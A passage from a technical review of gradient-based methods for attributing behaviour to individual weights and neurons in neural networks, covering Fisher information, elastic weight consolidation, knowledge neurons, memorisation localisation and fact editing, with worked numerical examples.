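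Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey worked on all three methods and designed most of the toy networks. Tests by other groups, on networks whose mechanisms the developers do not know beforehand, would therefore be stronger evidence. Adversarial removal would be useful in such tests. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody had measured how well SPD's decompositions held up under adversarial removal, although SPD had by then been applied to one layer of GPT-2.

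### Information planted in chosen weights

Researchers can know which weights in a full-sized language model hold a piece of information if they plant it there themselves. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. All the models had been trained on text published before then, so none could have already memorised the sentences.

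1. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and chose a small random share of its feedforward neurons, spread over all the layers.
2. They trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons, until the model's average loss on the sentence was below 0.05. This corresponds to a typical probability of more than 95% for each correct token.
3. They gave the trained model and the sentence to a localisation method, which had to name k% of the neurons in each layer.
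4. They measured recall, the share of the chosen neurons that the method named. Naming neurons at random gives an average recall of k%.

Chang and colleagues compared five methods. One ranks neurons by their activations on the sentence, and another uses path-averaged gradients with respect to the activations. A third, Zero-Out, is a brute-force search that switches neurons off to find which matter most. The remaining two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from network pruning. They learn a multiplier for every neuron, with a penalty that pushes the multipliers towards zero unless reproducing the sentence requires the neuron.

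Scaling a neuron's activation throughout a text has the same effect as scaling all of its outgoing weights. The path-averaged scores therefore also apply to those weights as a group, but not to individual weights.

All five methods found the planted information to some degree. The two pruning methods performed well, especially Hard Concrete. Like SPD, both learn importances by running the model with many parts altered at once. The brute-force search did not stand out, perhaps because it switches off one neuron at a time and so misses joint effects.

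The benchmark counts only the weights that store the new information as correct, so it can penalize a method for naming other weights that the output depends on. Suppose someone trains the four-weight network to return 9 instead of 6 at x = 1, and allows only c to change. Training raises c from 3 to 4.5. The output is now the product of a = 2 and c = 4.5, and removing either weight lowers it to 0, so the removal score of 9 is exact for both. The benchmark would still count a as a mistake, because only c changed in training.

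A planted sentence also depends on many older weights, including those that handle grammar and common words. High recall is good evidence that a method can find where training stored something, but low recall is harder to interpret because the method may have found older weights that the sentence also depends on. Someone who still has the original model can find the changed weights without a localisation method, by subtracting the old weights from the new ones.

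Random placement also makes the task artificial. Ordinary training can change any weight and may concentrate information in certain layers, while the benchmark spreads it evenly. A method trained to favor particular layers would do badly on the benchmark, even if ordinary models do concentrate information in those layers.

### A deletion test for comparison

Chang and colleagues paired the planted sentences with a second benchmark for text that models had memorised in their original training. The neurons that store such text are not known in advance, so this benchmark returns to testing by removal. The researchers switch off the neurons that each method identifies as responsible for one passage, then measure how much of that passage the model can still complete and whether it can still reproduce the other memorised passages.

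The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order. This agreement matters more than either ranking alone because the benchmarks have different weaknesses. Planting has a known answer, but the arrangement it tests is artificial. Deletion tests a natural arrangement, although the correct answer is unknown. A method that did well only because of a quirk in one benchmark would be unlikely to do equally well in the other.

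Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage. With every method, however, it was difficult to erase the target without also damaging other memorised passages.

Deletion can also be slow. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* tested ways to remove memorised noise and planted triggers from models, and found that most of the earlier strategies it examined, including those of Chang and colleagues, traded off speed and effectiveness.

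The damage to other passages would not show up in the planted benchmark, because each copy of the model learns a single sentence and recall measures only the share of planted neurons that a method finds. A method could find all of them without showing whether they are used only for that sentence.

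## From one output to behaviour across many inputs

Each gradient is computed for a single target on a single input, so one gradient can't show whether a weight matters for one sentence or many. Scoring weights for a behaviour that covers many inputs, such as adding numbers correctly, requires a set of inputs, a target for each one, and a rule for combining the results. Each of these choices can change which weights score highest.

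### Rules for combining scores

The derivative of y = w x with respect to w is x, so it is 1 at the input x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. The mean of these two derivatives is 0, even though changing w changes both outputs. Their mean absolute value is 1, and so is their root mean square (the square root of the mean of their squares).

The next table applies the same three rules to three weights over 100 inputs.

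| Derivative of the output | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on half the inputs, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 on one input, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The signed mean is the derivative of the average output, so it suits behaviours that are averages, such as a general lean towards answering yes. The mean absolute value gives the typical size of the effect on one input, whatever its direction. The root mean square also ignores direction, but squaring gives large effects more influence. Under this measure, a weight with a strong effect on one input in 100 can get the same score as a weight with a modest effect on all of them. The largest absolute value over all the inputs is better than any average for finding rare but critical uses of a weight.

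The mean square equals the square of the signed mean plus the variance of the derivative across inputs. Comparing the signed mean with the root mean square therefore shows how consistent a weight's effect is. The mean square comes entirely from the signed mean in the first row of the table and entirely from the variance in the second.

Whether signs cancel also depends on the target chosen for each input. Suppose y = w x + v is the logit of answer A minus the logit of answer B, and A is right at x = 1 while B is right at x = −1. With y as the target, the signed mean of the gradient is 0 for w and 1 for v. If the target is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, it equals w + v at x = 1 and w − v at x = −1, so the signed mean is 1 for w and 0 for v. This second target is suited to studying accuracy, because raising w favours the right answer on both inputs, while raising v favours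 A even where B is right. The root mean square of the gradient is 1 for both weights with either target, so it doesn't distinguish them.

A language model's loss on a passage is averaged over the passage's tokens, so one backward pass returns the average of the tokens' gradients. Positive and negative gradients can therefore cancel within a passage, before any rule is applied to combine scores across passages. A weight that makes some tokens more likely and others less likely can score near zero on the whole passage, and squaring that score afterwards does not recover the lost effects.

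A weight's importance score also depends on the mix of inputs. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) points out that averaging importance over two batches of training data lowers the score of a weight that is vital to only one of them. For example, if a weight's gradient has a mean square of 1 on arithmetic and 0 on everything else, the weight scores 0.05 on a test set that is 5% arithmetic.

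### Fisher information

Fisher information is the mean squared gradient of the log-probability. For weight w_i it is

F_i = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. Without the square, the sum would always be zero. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their derivatives add up to 0.

Fisher information measures how much a small change in the weights changes the network's whole set of predictions. It is the second derivative of the KL divergence between the old and new predictions (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*). A small change δ in one weight therefore produces a divergence of about ½ F_i δ², where F_i is the Fisher information for that weight.

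It is also closely related to the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, −log p. We write p′ and p″ for the first and second derivatives of p with respect to the weight.

1. The second derivative of log p is p″/p − (p′/p)².
2. Averaging over the answers, with the network's own probabilities, turns p″/p into Σ p″, which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1.
3. The average second derivative of −log p is therefore the average of (p′/p)², which is the Fisher information.

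Fisher information is the second derivative the loss would have if the labels were distributed as the network predicts. With real labels, this second derivative, the Hessian, also includes a term multiplied by the network's remaining errors, as it does for squared error. Kunstner and colleagues prove that this term vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly.

The exact calculation takes a separate gradient for every possible answer. Drawing one answer at random from the network's predictions is faster and gives the right result on average. Many programs instead use the label in the dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher that some pruning methods use. The empirical Fisher is easy to confuse with the Fisher information matrix. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), for instance, defines the Fisher information matrix with labels from the data.

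*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) argued that observed labels give a considerably less useful measure of curvature than labels drawn from the network's predictions. According to Kunstner and colleagues, the two measures are guaranteed to agree at a minimum of the loss only if the network can represent the true probabilities and has enough data for its size. Using observed labels also saves no computation compared with drawing one label from the predictions.

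The difference is large in the earlier example, where the right answer has a logit of w = 6, the other answer has a logit of 0, and the right answer's probability p is 0.9975. The exact Fisher information for w is p(1 − p), or 0.0025, which equals the second derivative of the loss. Using the observed label instead gives (1 − p)², or 0.000006, which is about 400 times smaller. A randomly drawn label usually gives 0.000006 too, but about once in 400 draws it gives 0.995. These values average to the exact Fisher information, but a reliable estimate takes many draws.

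### Protecting weights from new training

The best-known use of Fisher information as a score for weights is elastic weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it to stop networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. After training on the old task, the method stores each weight's value w_i* and its score F_i. Training on the new task then minimises

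new loss + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Weights with high scores stay close to their old values, while the others can move more freely. The user chooses λ to balance old tasks against new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on sets of digit-recognition tasks and on Atari games learned one after another.

The original paper did not specify how to compute the scores, as *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes, and later programs computed them in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of these methods on small photographs divided into five tasks of two classes each. The table shows the final accuracy of each method with its best λ, averaged over 30 runs.

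| Labels in the squared gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every label, weighted by its probability | 84.9% |
| Every label, on 500 old images only | 84.6% |
| One label drawn from the predictions | 83.8% |
| Observed label | 83.3% |
| Observed label, adding up 128 images before squaring | 83.4% |
| No penalty | 69.5% |

Adding gradients before squaring them lets opposite signs cancel. For y = w x, a batch containing x = 1 and x = −1 gives w a score of zero. Van de Ven thinks adding first is probably the most common version in research on continual learning, because standard software returns only the combined gradient of a batch. In this test, adding first did no worse than squaring each image's gradient separately, although it needed a different range of λ.

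Van de Ven concludes that exact calculation works substantially better than the approximations. The evidence is modest, since exact calculation's lead of 1.6 points over observed labels is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent. All five versions clearly beat training without a penalty. But the comparison omits a penalty that treats every weight equally, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from protecting the right weights.

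### Scores that shrink as confidence grows

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace a weakness of the observed-label version to confident predictions. For a last-layer weight that connects an activation h to the logit of answer k, the squared gradient is

(p_k − y_k)² h²

where y_k is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. As the network becomes confident and correct, each p_k approaches y_k and all the scores approach zero.

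Their remedy is to reverse the sign of every logit before the softmax when computing the scores. In the example with w = 6, this lowers the right answer's probability from 0.9975 to 0.0025 and raises the squared gradient from 0.000006 to 0.995. For a model that learned four image-and-language tasks in sequence, the final accuracy averaged over the tasks was 52.6% with this change and 43.0% without it.

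Reversing the logits can also give high scores to the wrong weights. The reversed probabilities must add up to 1, so a wrong answer can get a large one, although Liu and Chang argue that the probabilities of wrong answers stay small. If the right answer has a logit of 6 and two wrong answers have logits of 0 and −6, the answer at −6 gets a reversed probability of 0.9975, and its weights score almost as high as those of the right answer. Liu and Chang criticise a rival method, Memory Aware Synapses, for this kind of unnecessary protection.

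Larger scores also strengthen the penalty at any given λ, so some of the improvement may come from protecting all the weights more. But both versions learned the last task equally well, which would be surprising if the new scores simply held every weight in place. For attribution, a simpler remedy is to use a logit difference as the target.

### Contrast sets

A weight that a language model uses for all text can score high on arithmetic, and removing it can make the model fail at arithmetic. To find weights specific to arithmetic, researchers need a contrast set, a second set of inputs that do not involve arithmetic.

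Suppose one weight has a root mean square score of 10 on arithmetic and 10 on ordinary prose, and another has scores of 2 and 0.1. The first weight ranks higher by arithmetic score alone, but dividing by the prose scores gives ratios of 1 and 20, which reverses the order. Ratios are unreliable when both scores are tiny, since a weight with scores of 0.001 and 0.00001 has a ratio of 100 but hardly affects the output. Adding 0.1 to each prose score before dividing changes the three ratios to about 1, 10 and 0.01.

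Whether a weight looks specific to a task depends on the contrast set. If the contrast set is prose, weights that process digits will look specific to arithmetic. Using text full of dates and prices instead may rule those weights out, and the weights that remain are more likely to take part in the calculation itself. Similarly, Sun and colleagues had to score several instructions to tell that their top components were largely specific to one instruction.

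The two sets should also match in length and difficulty. If the target is the loss and the model is more confident on the contrast set, all the scores on that set shrink and every weight looks specific to the behaviour. Dividing each set's scores by their total before comparing them removes this difference in scale.

### How concentrated the scores are

Concentration is the smallest share of weights that holds a given share of the total score. We can measure it by sorting the weights by score and counting how many of the top ones are needed to reach, say, 80% of the total. With scores of 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the top three weights reach 80%, so 30% of the weights hold 80% of the score. If all ten scores were equal, eight weights would be needed.

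The measured concentration depends on the kind of score. Squaring the same ten numbers gives the top weight alone 81% of the total, so a figure based on Fisher information is not comparable with one based on the absolute value of w g. Some concentration also arises by chance. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, the top 19% of weights would hold half the total.

Averaging scores over inputs can hide how concentrated they are for each input. If the output for each of 100 inputs depends on a different 1% of the weights, the average scores are spread across all the weights. Measuring concentration separately for each input would reveal this.

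Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, studied how scores are distributed in Llama-2-7B, a language model with 32 layers. They took the absolute value of w g for each weight and averaged it over 64 samples from each of three datasets, which contained yes-or-no reading questions, coding problems and multiple-choice exam questions. Relatively many weights had a large effect on the output in layers 2 to 17, but only a few did in the deeper layers. The first layer was also sparse, although the abstract describes the shallow layers as dense without mentioning this exception.

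The finding is based on histograms of the scores. A layer whose scores are all small will have few that count as large, even when the scores are nearly equal. The share-of-total measure would distinguish layers with low scores from layers in which a few weights dominate.

Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of inputs by computing the cosine similarity between their lists of scores in each layer. When the inputs came from different datasets, their scores were more similar in the first 12 layers than in the later ones. In the later layers, the reading and exam questions had similar scores, while the scores for coding differed from both. Three other models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, showed the same general trend.

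High similarity in the dense layers could partly be an artefact of using absolute values. These are never negative, so even unrelated lists of scores have a positive cosine similarity. It is about 0.64 if the scores are the absolute values of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero, and lower if a few large scores dominate. Unrelated scores would therefore look more alike in dense layers than in sparse ones. But for pairs from the same dataset, similarity was about the same in shallow and deep layers, so sparsity alone does not explain why similarity between different datasets fell in the deep layers. The result supports using contrast sets, especially in the shallow layers, where different kinds of text gave similar scores.

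To test the pattern of dense and sparse layers, Wang and colleagues pruned half the weights of three models. They removed 45% from the dense layers and 55% from the others, and compared this with removing 50% everywhere. The uneven split gave slightly better perplexity in all three models, with 6.38 instead of 6.46 in Llama-2-7B. That model's accuracy was higher on a sentence-completion test (34.4% instead of 29.3%) but lower on the reading questions (73.0% instead of 77.7%). The accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test had only 256 questions and a standard error of nearly 3 points. The results therefore give only weak support for the pattern, and the experiment tests how many weights matter in each layer rather than which ones.

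### Many weights, one direction

A mechanism can be simple even if it is spread over many weights. Let f be the sum of a million weights divided by 1,000. Every derivative is 0.001, so no weight stands out. But f depends on only one direction in parameter space, the one in which all the weights increase equally. Moving a distance of 1 in that direction increases f by 1, and moving at right angles to it doesn't change f.

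For one target on one input, only the part of a weight change that lies along the gradient affects the output to first order. Counting the directions that affect the output is therefore informative only across several inputs. If two inputs have gradients of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the gradients lie on the same line, and changing the weights in the direction (1, −1) affects neither output to first order. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), changing the weights in any direction affects at least one output to first order. The scores for single weights are the same in both cases, because each weight has a root mean square score of 1.

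The full Fisher matrix preserves this information because it also contains the average product of the derivatives for each pair of weights. For the two pairs of gradients above, this average is 1 when the gradients share a line and 0 when they do not. Elastic weight consolidation usually keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which leaves these products out. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) approximates the matrix with a single direction, for models that generate data by removing noise. Parameter components also describe mechanisms as vectors over many weights.

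Muriithi and colleagues search for directions that change how a network responds to rotation.

1. They compute the derivative of every output with respect to every weight on a set of test inputs, and put the results in a matrix J. Each column of J belongs to one weight.
2. They choose a desired change in the outputs, η. One choice rotates the function the network has learned. Another makes the function more symmetric.
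3. They find the weight change c for which J c is closest to η. Any remaining difference is a change that no small adjustment of the weights can produce.

Many different weight changes can have the same effect on the outputs, so Muriithi and colleagues choose the smallest. They adjust for each weight's sensitivity because otherwise rescaling a ReLU layer in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged would shift the attribution between weights. The share of a direction assigned to each weight therefore depends partly on a convention, but the whole direction's effect on the outputs does not.

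The test inputs can also distort the result. One of the networks learned the motion of a particle in a rotationally symmetric force field. Muriithi and colleagues tested it on 480 points arranged in circles, because a square grid, which lacks that symmetry, had mixed up the two kinds of change.

As in the disc-and-ring experiment, the directions in the force-field network were reliable only locally. A fixed direction worked for the first few steps, and then errors accumulated. The direction shows how to adjust a behaviour slightly from the current weights, so subtracting a large multiple of it may not remove the behaviour.

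### Long generated answers

Some behaviours, such as writing a working program or a helpful letter, appear only in long answers. A language model writes an answer by choosing one token after another, and a person or a program then grades the finished text. The grade has no useful derivative with respect to the weights, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves every token the same, and when it does switch a token, the grade can jump.

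One substitute is the log-probability of a fixed reference answer, which has a gradient because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. But it measures how likely the model is to write that exact text, when many other texts might be just as good. It also gives more influence to tokens the model is unsure of, since each token's gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. Other things being equal, a choice of wording with probability 0.3 counts 70 times as much as a digit with probability 0.99, even if only the digit matters for correctness.

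Using the difference between the log-probabilities of a good answer and a bad one reduces this problem. If the two answers begin with the same tokens, the log-probabilities of those tokens cancel exactly. But the pair still represents only one way of being right and one way of being wrong.

The expected grade, unlike the grade of a single answer, does have a useful derivative. Let p(a) be the probability of answer a and R(a) its grade. The expected grade is Σ p(a) R(a), and its derivative with respect to a weight w is

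Σ p(a) R(a) · ∂ log p(a) / ∂w

The gradient of the expected grade is an average over the model's own answers, so researchers can estimate it by sampling answers, grading them, and averaging each grade multiplied by the gradient of that answer's log-probability. For example, suppose the model gives a good answer with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, their grades are 1 and 0, and w is the good answer's logit minus the bad one's. A good answer contributes 0.1 and a bad one contributes 0, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the derivative of the expected grade with respect to w.

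This estimate is very noisy for long answers. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the terms are uncorrelated when the model samples the answer itself, so their variances add. If 400 terms have equal variance, the sum's standard deviation is 20 times that of one term. Subtracting the average grade from every grade usually reduces the noise without changing the expected result, but a weight that affects only a few decisive tokens can still be hard to detect.

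An internal signal, such as the one Sun and colleagues used for instruction following, avoids sampling but may capture only part of the behaviour. With any of these substitutes, researchers still need to change the highest-scoring weights, then generate and grade new answers, both on the behaviour and on a contrast set.

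## Facts, memorised text and skills in language models

Researchers have used gradients to search language models for the neurons or weights used to recall a single fact, reproduce a memorised passage, or perform a skill such as judging whether a review is positive. A fact has one right answer and a few ways of asking for it, while a skill covers thousands of inputs. The best-known studies date from 2021 to 2024 and mostly used small models. Later researchers have built on their methods but disputed their findings.

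### Single facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons involved in recalling facts in BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks in text. It has 12 layers with 3,072 feedforward neurons each, 36,864 in total. The target is the probability of the right answer to a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The search has three steps.

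1. For each of several phrasings of the fact, compute a path-averaged score for every neuron, moving its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps.
2. For each phrasing, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass for a large share of the phrasings, initially 70%. This is meant to filter out neurons that respond to the wording.

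The search covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth", and found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70% threshold until the average was between two and five, so the small number is a result of their choice and not a discovery about BERT.

When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons using gradients, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, the number of neurons per fact was similar, but the averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

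Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen by activation had almost no effect. This supports the gradient scores, although the test is close to what the scores already estimate. When only one neuron's activation is varied, its path-averaged score equals the effect of switching it off. Scoring every neuron separately would take about 6.6 million backward passes for a fact with nine phrasings. The search took only 13.3 seconds, so it probably varied many neurons at once, and in that case the scores can differ from the effect of switching off each neuron alone.

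Dai and colleagues also edited weights directly to replace one answer with another. From the outgoing weights of about four knowledge neurons, they subtracted the vector for the old answer and added a multiple of the vector for the new one. The model's answer changed for 48.5% of the facts they tried and became the intended one for 34.4%. When they edited the same number of random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%. Most of the knowledge neurons are in the top layers, and they don't report choosing the random ones from the same layers, so depth may explain part of the difference.

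They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the outgoing weights of 20 neurons to zero. The table shows the model's perplexity before and after.

| Erased relation | Facts with this relation | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

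The damage to other facts was small. But a perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT typically gave the right answer a probability below 0.1%, so it could barely predict people's birthplaces or occupations to begin with. The results for citizenship and work location are therefore more meaningful, but they have no random baseline.

### Knowledge or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". The search selected the plural neuron for every noun the researchers paired with "these" or "those". The grammar neurons were as few as the fact neurons and were also in the top layers, so facts are not the only thing for which the search finds such a small set.

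Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often appears before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of words occurring together, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an oversimplification.

They also found that switching off the neurons changed the model's choice between a right and a wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. This is compatible with the earlier fall of 29%, because an answer whose probability drops from 0.6 to 0.43 can still be the most likely. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on other models in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

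These objections weaken the claim that a few neurons store a fact, but they do not contradict the narrower claim that the answer's probability depends on those neurons more than on most others.

Small effects on other facts are also weak evidence that neurons are specific to one fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), which extends the search to models that process images, compares several ways of selecting neurons. One of the older methods disturbed other knowledge least, but it also suppressed the target less, which would be expected if the neurons it selected had little effect on anything.

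*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a more recent study of grammar, uses gradients with respect to the weights to find which weights would have to change for a model to predict a different German article in a sentence. It trains a small network to compress each gradient into one number and expand that number into a weight update. Applying the update shows which articles become more or less likely. The overlap between updates for different articles measures how much the model reuses the same weights, which a list of neurons for one article can't show.

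### Memorised passages

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with public training data, recites memorised passages. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from that data and let it write the next 50. It reproduced all 50 for 442 passages, which they classed as memorised. For 12,422 others, it made a mistake within the first 11 tokens it wrote.

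Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens of each passage with respect to the weights. They scored each weight matrix by the largest absolute derivative among its weights. Passages the model had not memorised had larger gradients overall, as expected, because the model predicted them with less confidence. For memorised passages, more of the gradient was in the lower layers.

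The value matrix of one attention head in a low layer stood out. This head attends mainly to rare tokens, which can be crucial for recall. In one passage, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation reduced the number of correctly reproduced tokens by 45. But Stoehr and colleagues also tried methods that copy activations between runs, and these pointed to different components.

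They then tested whether training only the high-gradient weights could make the model forget a passage. They selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients, on the order of 100,000 weights, and trained them for ten steps. The training objective was to raise the loss on the passage, with a KL divergence penalty for changing the model's predictions on a set of other passages.

Training only the selected weights made the model forget more of the memorised passages, and damaged the others less, than training all the weights. Training a random 0.1% of the weights failed. In a second test, the researchers trained the model to replace each passage with a slightly different continuation. This was harder, and training the selected weights worked about as well as training all of them. In both tests, it was difficult to change memorised passages without affecting others.

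The penalty acts as a contrast set during training, but it should not affect which weights the method selects. At the original weights, the KL divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The method therefore selects the weights with the largest gradients on the memorised passages, even if other text depends on them just as strongly.

### Layers or scattered neurons

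Stoehr and colleagues emphasise lower layers, which conflicts with an older view that networks memorise in their last layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested that view on image classifiers by giving 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them.

Their layer experiments found no special location for the memorised labels.

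- The mislabelled images contributed about as much to the gradient as all the correctly labelled ones together, but no single layer stood out.
- Returning the last layers to their weights from earlier in training had little effect on accuracy for the mislabelled images.
- Resetting one layer and retraining it only on correctly labelled images restored nearly all the wrong answers for most layers. The rest of the network must therefore have held enough information to reproduce them.

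The third result is a case of redundancy. A layer can help produce a memorised answer even when a replacement layer, newly trained without that example, would work equally well.

Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons, counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. For each image, they subtracted the average loss on other images from the loss on that image, and used the gradient of this difference to score the neurons. They removed the neuron with the highest score and repeated the process until the network's answer changed. Unlike Stoehr and colleagues' penalty, the subtracted term affects which neurons are selected.

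In a small network called ResNet-9, changing the answer took an average of 5.1 neuron removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Accuracy on the other images was also about 10% higher after the search ran on a mislabelled image than after it ran on a correctly labelled one. The removed neurons were scattered over several layers.

One explanation is that a few neurons store each wrong label. Another is that most of the network has learned features that favour the right label, so a little damage is enough to change a wrong answer. Counting how many randomly chosen neurons must be removed to change each answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

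Maini and colleagues also showed that training can force memorisation into chosen neurons. They assigned a few neurons to each training image and activated them only when that image appeared. On CIFAR-10, switching off all these neurons after training lowered accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. Like planting information in chosen weights, this shows where a network can store something, but ordinary training may store it elsewhere.

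Later work on language models has not settled which layers memorisation depends on. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) made models memorise wrong labels in 12 language tasks and found that the layers involved depended on the task. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts the evidence for lower layers with a finding that switching off attention in the highest layers reduces word-for-word recall while preserving performance. It also reviews evidence that recall relies on many triggers spread through a passage and on the model's general language ability, in which case recall would have no single location.

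Some recent methods don't use gradients. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly each feedforward block's output directly favours the next memorised token. It divides this by the block's highest value for any token and keeps up to five layers with a ratio above 0.2. Because the ratio covers only direct effects, it misses blocks that act only through later layers.

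### Skills learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower task. Researchers then have checkpoints from before and after, so they can ask which of the changed weights account for the new skill. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues studied this in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), using RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, and 13 tasks such as judging sentiment. They used a method they call grafting, which copies a small set of fine-tuned weights into the original model and leaves the rest unchanged.

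Their method learns the set over 100 steps instead of computing it from a single gradient. As in *Matryoshka attribution*, each weight has a score that sets how far it moves from its original value to its fine-tuned one, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The search starts from the weights that changed most in fine-tuning. The first step depends on the first-order replacement scores, and later steps account for interactions between weights.

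Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on each task when there was plenty of training data. The graft averaged 91.3% accuracy on single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0% for the fine-tuned model, and 80.9% compared with 84.3% on two-sentence tasks. The 95% figure slightly overstates the recovery because guessing also gets some answers right. On QNLI, a two-choice task, the graft reached 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, so the graft recovered about 91% of the fine-tuned model's improvement over guessing.

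At this size, random weights and the weights that had moved most both did much worse than the learned set. The second comparison matters more because it shows that gradients provide useful information beyond how far each weight moved.

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained one model on eight datasets at once and learned a separate set of weights for each. The sets overlapped little, and grafting one mostly helped its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the sets for a group of tasks retained around 70% of the improvement on those tasks and helped unrelated ones little. This is more direct evidence that the sets are specific to their tasks than a small change in perplexity elsewhere.

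However, whether a small set exists depends on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues got their main results with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, they found no small graft that worked well. A likely reason is that AdamW rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients also move substantially, which spreads the change over more of the network. Adding a small penalty on the total movement of the weights made small grafts possible again.

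The skill also relies on weights outside the graft. Setting even 10% of the fine-tuned weights to zero destroyed performance, while a graft of 0.01% worked because the other weights came from the original model. The graft therefore contains the weights that fine-tuning needed to change, but the output depends on many more.

*Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead finds weights that a fine-tuned language model performs better without, by learning which ones to set to zero.

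### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Dai and colleagues, like many others, supported their choice of neurons by editing them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind this practice, that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They located facts with causal tracing, which uses activations.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
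2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring the saved activations of a few neighbouring layers at one token. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers.

They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one feedforward matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

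Edits generally did not work better in layers with larger tracing effects, although they should have if the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

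A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Layer choice explained less of the variation in these tests, an average of 58.5% across all the combinations. This left more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came when the edit had to restore the right answer on a noisy prompt, the situation that tracing measures.

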